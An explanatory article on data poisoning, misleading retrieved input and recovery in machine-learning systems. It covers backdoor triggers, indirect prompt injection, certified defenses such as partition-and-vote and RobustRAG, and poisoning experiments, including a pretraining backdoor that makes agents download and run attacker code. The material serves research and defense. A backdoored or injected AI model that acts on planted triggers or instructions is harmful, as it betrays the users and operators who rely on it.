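# Data poisoning, misleading inputs and autonomous recovery in machine-learning systems

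## What data poisoning, misleading input and recovery mean

Data poisoning means putting harmful or false material in the data a machine-learning model learns from. Misleading input is false or irrelevant material that a model reads while answering, such as a line in the prompt, a web page, the result of a tool or a note in stored memory. It can cause errors even in a model whose training was sound. Both threats exist because modern systems learn from text that strangers wrote and take in more of it whenever someone asks a question. Autonomous recovery means that a system returns to an acceptable level of performance after a failure without a person changing its code, prompt, data or weights, or rolling it back to an earlier version.

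Recovery has to begin with detecting that something is wrong. Well-made poisoned data is hard to detect, so the study of corruption and the study of recovery are connected.

### One false claim on two routes

Suppose that a road bridge can bear 14 tonnes and that someone puts up a web page giving the limit as 40.

The bridge page may end up in the text used to train a large language model, a program that continues text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest part of training, the model processes a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. If the collection includes the bridge page, and especially if it includes many copies of the claim, the weights may change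 in a way that makes the model more likely to produce 40.

Post-training follows in shorter stages, with smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, collect people's judgements of which answers are better, and reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. A false limit could also enter here, through a bad example answer or a dishonest rating.

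*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) explains that anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting content into pretraining data, whereas poisoning post-training requires access to a part of the pipeline that ordinary web users do not have. However, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that developers may deliberately gather post-training data from large numbers of people. Some of those people could be dishonest, so the distinction is less sharp in practice.

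The same page can also cause a wrong answer without changing the model's weights, through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's prompt. If a lorry driver asks about the bridge and the system finds the false page, the model answers 40 tonnes. The same model answers 14 tonnes when another driver's search finds the highway authority's page.

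Misleading input can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, a program that runs the model in a loop. The model's output selects a tool, the tool runs, and its result goes into the next prompt. An agent that plans deliveries might read the false page and book a 30-tonne lorry over the bridge. If the agent also saves the false limit to memory, that limit can reappear in later sessions, even after the page is gone.

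Writers disagree about what counts as "poisoning". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, find that some researchers use the word only for tampering with data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) extends the word to tampering with an agent's memory and retrieval store, but Vassilev and colleagues classify a doctored retrieval database under indirect prompt injection. The simplest rule is to call it data poisoning if the material goes into training and misleading input if it goes only into the prompt.

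Data poisoning is deliberate, whereas a misleading page may be a deliberate lie, contain a typing error or be ten years out of date. Both differ from hallucination. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for confident but false or unsupported output and treats it mainly as a reliability problem, with no attacker involved. For example, a model that makes up a limit of 40 tonnes, without any page to support it, is hallucinating.

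### What a poisoner may want

Some attackers try to make a model worse at everything so that people stop relying on it. The security literature calls this availability poisoning. One crude method against a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) is to attach wrong labels to training examples. In the bridge story, the attacker would garble weight limits across the whole country until the model was useless for planning any route. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance figures usually reveal this sort of attack because the harm is so large.

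A planted belief or preference is narrower. The model still performs well in general, but it gives the wrong limit for this one bridge, or favours one company's products whenever someone asks for a recommendation. The poisoned data need not contain anything false. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks on classifiers, in which every altered example still carries the label that a human judge would give it. By analogy, many truthful but one-sided pages might teach a language model a preference, and a fact-checker would find no errors in them to remove.

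With a backdoor, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. The poisoned model gives the bridge's limit as 14 tonnes to nearly everyone, and as 40 only to those whose question contains the trigger. A trigger can be a particular word, though Fendley and colleagues also count subtler cues, such as sentence structure. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats both backdoors and planted beliefs as targeted attacks. It is useful to distinguish them because a tester can find a planted belief by asking about the bridge, but will find a backdoor only if the question also happens to include the trigger.

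Either way, the likely outcome is a silent failure, in which a wrong result looks normal and nothing shows that recovery is needed. For example, an answer of "40 tonnes" looks as normal as "14 tonnes".

### False statements and injected commands

A retrieved page can contain instructions as well as claims. If the page with the wrong limit also included a line telling the model to disregard its user and do some other task, that line would be an injected instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a document or other resource that a third party controls. They attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

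Developers have responded by tying an instruction's authority to its source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, sets out a "chain of command" that decides which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to "principals". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an early version of OpenAI's rules, quotes a provision that treats any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow".

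None of this helps with the bridge, because a model can follow the rule perfectly, ignore every instruction on the page, and still tell the driver 40 tonnes. The system fetched the page for exactly that information. The model needs a way to judge whether the source is reliable. Anthropic lists how to weigh search results of differing reliability as a separate topic on which it might give Claude more specific guidance.

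The line between injected instructions and misinformation is not always clear. A false statement that one software tool is obsolete and another has replaced it may steer an agent about as well as an order would. Protection against injection still depends on working out who is entitled to give orders, while protection against misinformation depends on working out what is true. Authority does not settle what is true, because an honest user with full authority can paste in a wrong figure. Injected instructions have their own large security literature, and good results there do not automatically carry over to false statements.

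### Attack success rate and dose

The usual measure of a poisoning attack is its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If testers give a model 200 questions containing the trigger and it gets the limit wrong on 150 of them, the rate is 75%. For a looser aim, such as inserting insults into the output, Fendley and colleagues describe a function that gives each output a score between 0 and 1, so the rate depends on who or what does the scoring. The rate also needs a baseline, because a clean model might get the limit wrong on 20 of those 200 questions.

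Two other measures help in judging how serious a given rate is. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs. If it matches that of an unpoisoned model, routine testing will not reveal the poisoning. Persistence is how well the planted behaviour survives new conditions, such as further training on clean data or an attempted defence. A third term, "stealthiness", may mean different things in different papers. Fendley and colleagues found it used both for poison that is hard to detect and for attacks that alter only a small fraction of the data.

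Researchers state the dose, or amount of poison, either as a number of documents or as a share of the training data. Five hundred poisoned pages are 0.05% of a collection of one million pages and 0.0005% of a collection of one hundred million. If the poison's effect depends on its share, larger collections are safer, because an attacker must write a hundred times as many pages to have the same effect on a collection a hundred times as large. Making the collection larger gives no protection if the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents. Hershkovitz's view that the number matters more rests on training experiments with large models.

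### Robustness, resilience and recovery

Home heating illustrates the remaining terms. Two houses are at 20 °C on a winter night when both boilers cut out. Three hours later, the well-insulated house is at 17 °C and the draughty one is at 12 °C. Robustness is the ability to keep performance up during a disturbance, so the insulated house is more robust.

Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, compare the robustness of two equal systems by subjecting both to the same disruption and measuring the performance each has left. They compare resilience by starting both systems from the same damage and measuring how much performance each regains in a fixed time. For example, suppose two houses have both cooled to 12 °C when their boilers come back on. If the house with bigger radiators reaches 19 °C after an hour and the other reaches only 14 °C, the warmer house is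 more resilient by this measure.

That is a narrow sense of the word, useful because it isolates recovery. The wider sense covers both withstanding a disturbance and regaining performance after it, and is closer to a definition from the US National Academies that Linkov and Kott also cite. They note that a system lacking robustness will often fail beyond recovery, which is a point in favour of the wider sense. If the draughty house gets cold enough for the pipes to freeze and burst, relighting the boiler no longer helps.

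A boiler that restarts by itself has recovered autonomously, whereas one that an engineer has to relight has been patched manually, however quickly the engineer comes. In a worse case, the boiler works but the thermostat is stuck reading 20 °C, so the heating never switches on and the house goes cold. A poisoned model that passes its routine tests is in much the same position, because it may have every means of correcting itself but no signal to start.

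### Why the cure depends on the route

If the false limit came from a retrieved page, removing that page from the prompt corrects the next answer. Vassilev and colleagues observe that retrieval lets developers change a system's knowledge without retraining the model. This also makes false information easy to remove. Some damage can remain after the page is gone, because the agent's lorry may already be on the road and the note in its memory has to be deleted separately.

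A falsehood learned in training is harder to correct. Taking the page off the web afterwards doesn't change the model, because the page has already influenced weights that also encode much else the model learned. Machine unlearning aims to remove that influence, though Vassilev and colleagues describe it mainly as a way to honour people's requests to have their own data removed from a model. Exact unlearning means retraining, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to cancel the influence of the unwanted records, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Both assume that somebody knows which records to remove, and after a successful poisoning, identifying them may be the hardest part. As a stopgap, developers can also put the true limit into the prompt, but this doesn't change the weights, and the error may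 return whenever the correction is missing.

Misleading input can also become poisoned training data. Hershkovitz points out that when developers feed retrieved material into later rounds of training, a contaminated page ends up in the weights. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a related path for injected instructions, in which a "student" model learns from a corrupted "teacher" agent's records of its work. A falsehood could presumably pass from teacher to student in the same way.

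Recovery is autonomous when the system corrects the error itself, for example by checking the highway authority's figure, detecting that the bridge page conflicts with it and discarding the page. If an engineer spots the page and blocks it, the fix is a manual patch, even though it takes only a minute.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems give the strongest assurance about corruption. Some yield a certificate, a proof that an output cannot change if an attacker corrupts at most a stated number of data items. A certificate covers only attacks within its assumptions, but it covers all of them, including those nobody has devised yet. In training experiments, researchers poison one model on purpose and compare it with a clean one. This can show whether poisoning causes an effect and how the effect varies with the amount of poison, at least for the models and data tested. Tests of defences measure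 how much of a known poison a filter or repair removes. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee.

Controlled prompt tests compare a model's answers to a question with and without an added false or irrelevant statement. This separates the effect of what the model reads in the prompt from the effect of what it learned in training. Observing the open web and deployed assistants can show that false material is circulating and that assistants repeat it, but outsiders often cannot tell whether an assistant's false statement came from its weights or from a page it had just retrieved.

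Recovery metrics define what counts as recovery and how to measure its speed, but they provide evidence only when someone applies them. Recovery experiments often use fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors in a test to see how a system copes. The experimenters therefore know exactly what went wrong and when. Case reports come from systems in real use and can show who noticed a failure and who repaired it, which determines whether the recovery was autonomous. They are a poor guide to how often systems fail, because organisations choose which failures to publish and silent failures may never be reported.

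## Mathematical guarantees against corrupted data

Suppose 101 sensors all give a reading of 10, and an attacker replaces one reading with 1,020. The mean rises from 10 to 20, but the median, the middle value once the readings are in order, is still 10. A larger false reading would raise the mean further, without limit. The attacker would have to control at least 51 readings to move the median at all.

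An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data an attacker must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. With 101 readings, it is 1/101 for the mean and 51/101 for the median. No estimate of a typical value can have a breakdown point much above one half, because once the false readings are the majority, they could be mistaken for the correct ones.

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all the examples, so it is sensitive to extreme values, as a mean is and a median generally isn't. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, or in a simple type of neural network. Earlier theoretical results applied only when the attacker controlled a large or constant share of the data. The proof does not establish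 whether a filter would catch the poisoned example.

### What robust statistics assumes about clean data

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. A standard starting point is Huber's contamination model, in which each data point comes from an attacker with some small fixed probability and from the true distribution otherwise. The median works well here for estimating a single number, but a model may have millions of weights, and small errors in each add up. If an attacker can shift the median by 0.01 in each of a million dimensions, the estimate moves by a Euclidean distance of 10.

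Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues worked on this high-dimensional case. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) credit them with 2016 guarantees for learning from unlabelled data and a 2019 training algorithm that provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced.

The 2019 result depends on assumptions about how the clean data is distributed. A reading of 1,020 must be wrong if uncorrupted sensors always read close to 10, but discarding it would be a mistake if they sometimes register a real surge. Web text is more like the second case, since the true weight limit of a small bridge may appear on one page in a billion. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples without any assumptions is not a well-defined task, and that each existing defence fails when its own assumption is false.

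Some guarantees in this tradition also cover only average accuracy. A model could keep 99% accuracy overall and still be wrong about the one bridge the attacker is targeting. A certificate is more useful against such an attack because it applies to a particular output.

### Certification by partition and vote

Levine and Feizi's method certifies individual outputs while assuming almost nothing about the data. It splits the training set into groups and trains a separate classifier on each. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a group. The assignment depends only on that example, so an attacker who adds poison cannot move the other examples to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random choices. The classifiers vote on each new input, and the label with the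 most votes becomes the output.

An extra example goes into only one group, so it can affect only one model and change only one vote. The certificate holds even against unknown attacks because the proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that model.

Suppose 100 models vote on whether a 30-tonne lorry may cross the bridge, and 70 vote "no" and 30 vote "yes". Each poisoned example can change at most one vote from "no" to "yes". After 19 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the answer is still "no". A twentieth can force a tie, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

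In general, if the winning label has *a* votes and its strongest rival has *b*, the number of added or deleted examples that cannot change the result is

*r* = (*a* − *b* − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours the rival and 0 if it favours the winner. In the lorry vote, *r* is 19 or 20. Editing an existing example counts as a deletion plus an addition, because the edited version may land in a different group. An *r* of 19 therefore covers only nine edited examples.

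The guarantee also applies when the collected data is already poisoned. If that data contains no more than *r* planted examples, the clean data would have given the same answer, so an operator does not need to know whether the collected data is clean.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger cannot fool a model trained on clean data. The models vote on the input containing the trigger, and the same arithmetic applies. The method cannot correct mistakes that models would make even with clean training data, so if those models would have misjudged the lorry, the certificate applies to that wrong answer.

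### The price in accuracy and computing

With *k* models, even a unanimous vote guarantees a prediction against at most *k*/2 additions or deletions of training examples. A stronger guarantee needs more models, so each learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified label.

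| Task and number of training images | Models | Accuracy | Additions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Everyday objects and animals (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects and animals (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Everyday objects and animals (50,000) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
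| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 images. On the harder tasks, adding models made the guarantee worse, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree on the right label. Nine images out of 50,000 is less than 0.02% of the data.

The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and take only the labels from its own group. On images of everyday objects, this version with 1,000 models was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. The method requires the images themselves to be trustworthy.

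Later work has improved on these figures, though there may not be much room left. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates by reusing each example in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit. If a learner needs *n* clean examples to predict correctly, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of size *N* can tolerate is roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. A better guarantee would then have to come from a model that learns from less data.

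These drawbacks are probably why no developer is known to partition the pretraining of a large model. Suppose a collection of one billion documents were split among 500 models. Total training compute need not increase, since each document still trains only one model, but each model would see just two million documents and be much weaker than one trained on the whole collection. Every question would also have to go through all 500 models. Even if they all gave the same answer, the guarantee would cover at most 250 planted documents, which one person with a script could publish in an afternoon. Covering 10,000 would take at least 20,000 models with 50,000 documents each. Slightly reworded copies of the same false claim would also scatter across the groups, so an attacker who publishes in bulk would reach many models without having to target them.

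### Why a certificate for a label does not cover a long text

Developers could still partition the much smaller datasets used in post-training, but an assistant writes sentences instead of choosing a label. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) give two reasons why the label certificate fails in this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. A certificate for the tenth token therefore holds only if the first nine stay the same. If poison can change the second token, every later one may change too. The models could instead vote on whole answers, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 to the power of 100 possible answers of 100 tokens. Models unaffected by the poison would phrase the same advice differently and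 split their votes.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, even if the harmless wording varies. Their algorithm for validity counts how many votes an attacker would have to take from the leading options to put the harmful one in front. For a passage of several tokens, all the models vote on one token before any moves on to the next, and the weakest position sets the guarantee for the whole passage.

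The stability tests used preference data, which records people's judgements of which answers are better, and 20 versions each of three small language models. Simple voting certified about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed training example, and less than one token on average against nine. A more elaborate voting rule raised the figure for one change to about eight tokens. The validity guarantees covered more tokens, with 20 to 25 against one change and eight or nine against nine.

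The strongest result is for systems that choose software tools, where the output is short and the options are known. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small model. For the median test case, an attacker would need to corrupt 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% for the model without this training, so about a third of the calls were wrong even without an attack. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel could bring the time back down but would require correspondingly more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

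All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so poisoned pretraining data could affect every vote at once. The certificate doesn't cover that risk.

### Answering from each retrieved passage separately

Voting takes much less computation when the untrusted material is a few retrieved passages, because one model can produce all the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents). RobustRAG gives the model one passage at a time, so that a false passage can affect only one of the separate answers, and then combines them.

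For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote across the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and an attacker plants one, which pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list. If the nine remaining honest passages split six to three, the planted one can only make the vote six to four. Planted passages cannot change the result whenever the winner's lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

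Free-text answers need a more flexible method, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. In one version, the system extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, discards the rare ones and has the model answer again using only the remaining keywords. In the other, the system takes the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens after reading each passage, and adds them up for each token. No single passage can contribute more than 1 to any total, which limits its influence.

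Xiang and colleagues tested these methods on about 100 questions per dataset, with one planted passage among ten. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, one model scored 81% without an attack, and 71% of its answers were guaranteed to stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. When the same model had to write short answers, the keyword method scored 71% without an attack, slightly above the 69% of an undefended system. However, only 38% of its answers were guaranteed to stay correct under attack. The defence made answering 1.16 to 3.65 times slower, and the guarantee no longer held when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

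The certificates are also less useful in operation than those from partition and vote. Xiang and colleagues compute them from the honest passages and the known correct answer, so the certificates can be used to evaluate a system on a test set, but a driver asking about the bridge would not get one. Reading passages in isolation also makes it hard to answer questions that combine facts from several sources, a problem Xiang and colleagues leave for future work.

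Later systems have tried to recover what is lost when a model reads each document separately. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents if two sets are the same size. The first model then reads the chosen documents together.

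If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would pick out exactly the honest documents as long as they were the majority. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance that a malicious document gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 16 honest documents, the theorem requires the checker to wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 3% of the time. The checker they used scores about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores do not translate directly into the theorem's error rates, but they don't suggest that the checker meets the requirement by much. Honest pages also sometimes contradict each other, for example when one of them gives the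 bridge's old limit.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The method forms every possible small group of retrieved passages and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. For instance, ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are clean. The theorem then limits how far the poison can move the embedding of the combined text. It does not limit how wrong the answer can be, since "14 tonnes" and "40 tonnes" could have very similar embeddings. The paper is also inconsistent about its assumptions. It states that clean and poisoned passages need not be clearly separable, but later relies on a "geometric separability assumption" to link the cluster to the clean passages.

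*RAGSentinel* (2026) presents a certified filter that removes passages whose internal representations in a separate model are outliers. It also assumes an honest majority, and that the attacker cannot query the separate model.

Voting can also take place earlier, when the search system chooses which documents to fetch. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee applies to a single decision, whereas a retriever selects several documents, and a planted document needs to be only one of them.

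The weak point of this approach is that it needs an honest majority. Xiang and colleagues state the condition more precisely, requiring that passages that are both honest and useful outnumber the malicious ones. A web search about an obscure bridge might find the highway authority's page, two pages with the false limit and seven about fishing. The false limit would then win the vote by two to one, and this would not contradict any theorem because the condition was not met.

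### Data that arrives over time

Many systems retrain regularly on new material, and an attacker who can post once can usually post many times. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) replaces the limit on the number of poisoned examples with a limit on time. Their system trains one new model in each period and takes a vote of the most recent ones.

If 24 models are each trained on a different month of data and vote on a prediction, an attack that began five months ago can have reached only the newest five. If the older 19 vote 14 to 5, the worst possible result is 14 to 10, however many examples the attacker added. A related theorem covers attacks of limited duration; for example, if each model learns from three months of data, a one-month attack can reach three models.

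The proof assumes that attackers cannot backdate their material, which is reasonable for a company that logs when its users submit data, or for a developer who records when a page first appeared. The bigger weakness is that attackers can start long before the vote. Even a unanimous vote of 24 monthly models gives no guarantee against an attack that began 13 months ago, and false web pages can easily stay up for longer than that. Voting with older models gives more protection but makes the system's knowledge more out of date.

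An attacker may also watch the model learn and adjust the poison in response. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the long-run average harm such an attacker can do. The limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model's current state, provided they supply only a fixed share of the data and choose values from a permitted range.

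Limiting the range of readings a program accepts limits how far an attacker can shift its estimate. Suppose a program keeps a running estimate of a quantity whose honest readings average 10, and moves the estimate slightly towards each new reading. If an attacker supplies 5% of the readings and the program accepts nothing above 30, the estimate settles at an average of at most 11. Without the cap, the attacker could push it as high as they liked, as with the mean of the 101 sensors.

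Bose and colleagues derived their certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They also tried them on a linear model of the kind that learns from users' ratings to score assistants' answers. They leave deep networks to future work.

### Impossibility results

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define the "memorization capacity" of a learning problem, which measures how vulnerable the problem is to backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must get the model to learn wrong answers for inputs with the trigger without getting worse on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that some natural problems lack the capacity for this, so no backdoor can succeed there. Large language models can memorise a great deal, so this guarantee probably does not cover them. Manoj and Blum also show that, under certain assumptions, filtering out backdoored examples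 is nearly equivalent to training a model that performs well despite them, so if one is too hard, the other probably is too.

The more recent *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be as secure as a cryptographic signature if the rule behind its triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning the outputs attached to them. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures. A backdoor with the same property would let only the poisoner produce triggers, and defenders could never work out the rule behind them.

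Suppose the attacker planted the backdoor with 500 training examples, some containing the trigger and some not, each paired with the output the attacker wanted. The model learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, so a defender who obtains 500 comparable examples can train a model to recognise it in the same way. If the rule for recognising the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn in a reasonable time, it was also too hard for the poisoned model, and the backdoor does not work. Hiding a secret key in the rule makes no difference, because the model could have learned about the key only from the same labels.

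Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem does not apply if an attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, tampers with the random choices made in training, or optimises the text of the poisoned examples against a secret key. Kaneko cites 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues as an example of a cryptographic backdoor that uses one of these methods. Most of these methods require more access than a person who posts web pages would have, although such a person could optimise poisoned text.

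The defender also needs full access to the model and, most importantly, labelled trigger examples. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from the analysis of past incidents. Both methods depend on someone having already detected the backdoor's effects, probably many times, and the theorem does not provide a way to detect them.

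## Training experiments on how much poison is enough

No certificate yet covers the pretraining of a large language model. The evidence on pretraining comes from experiments in which researchers add a known amount of poisoned data to the training set and measure what the model learns.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues made a model treat arbitrary words as negative by adding about 100 poisoned examples to its instruction training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived later safety training, especially in larger models. That same year, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. To poison 0.1% of a trillion tokens, an attacker would have to place a billion poisoned tokens, or roughly 600,000 documents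 of the length used in the next experiment.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

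The poison taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict from the ones before them. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it, because by then the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The larger model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text but was not visibly better protected. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training at each size, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

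A backdoor that produces gibberish is unusual because it only requires the model's output to collapse. Souly and colleagues therefore tested one that switches coherent text from English to German. To save computing power, they continued pretraining a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights, using data in which 0.1% to 5% was poisoned. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor again worked about equally well whatever their share of the data.

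The one exception involved batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor depends partly on how many separate adjustments include poison. Poisoned web pages scattered through a huge collection would rarely share a batch, so this would not usually hinder an attacker.

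The poisoned 6.9-billion-weight model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard tests of language and reasoning, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and it makes up much of post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

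They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the English-to-German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas fit nearly as well, so the exact shape shouldn't carry much weight.

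The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given way of training, so neither 250 documents nor 50 examples is a general threshold. Raising the learning rate (which sets how far each batch moves the weights) from the lowest to the highest setting tested reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Later clean training weakened these backdoors. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the success rate of the German backdoor. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poison brought the success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight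 model.

In these experiments, a small amount of poison was enough to plant a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through realistic post-training, so the results don't show whether the behaviour would reach users. The researchers also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

### An agent backdoor that survived clean post-training

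*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a more dangerous behaviour through both pretraining and post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They trained the models first on example answers, then on human preferences between answers, and then with rewards for completing computer tasks correctly.

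The planted behaviour was to download and run a program controlled by the attacker. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text, a kind of file path that a user at a particular company might well mention in a request. The other version used a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page.

The researchers gave the agent each test prompt 32 times. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

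| Trigger | Weights | Single attempt | At least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |

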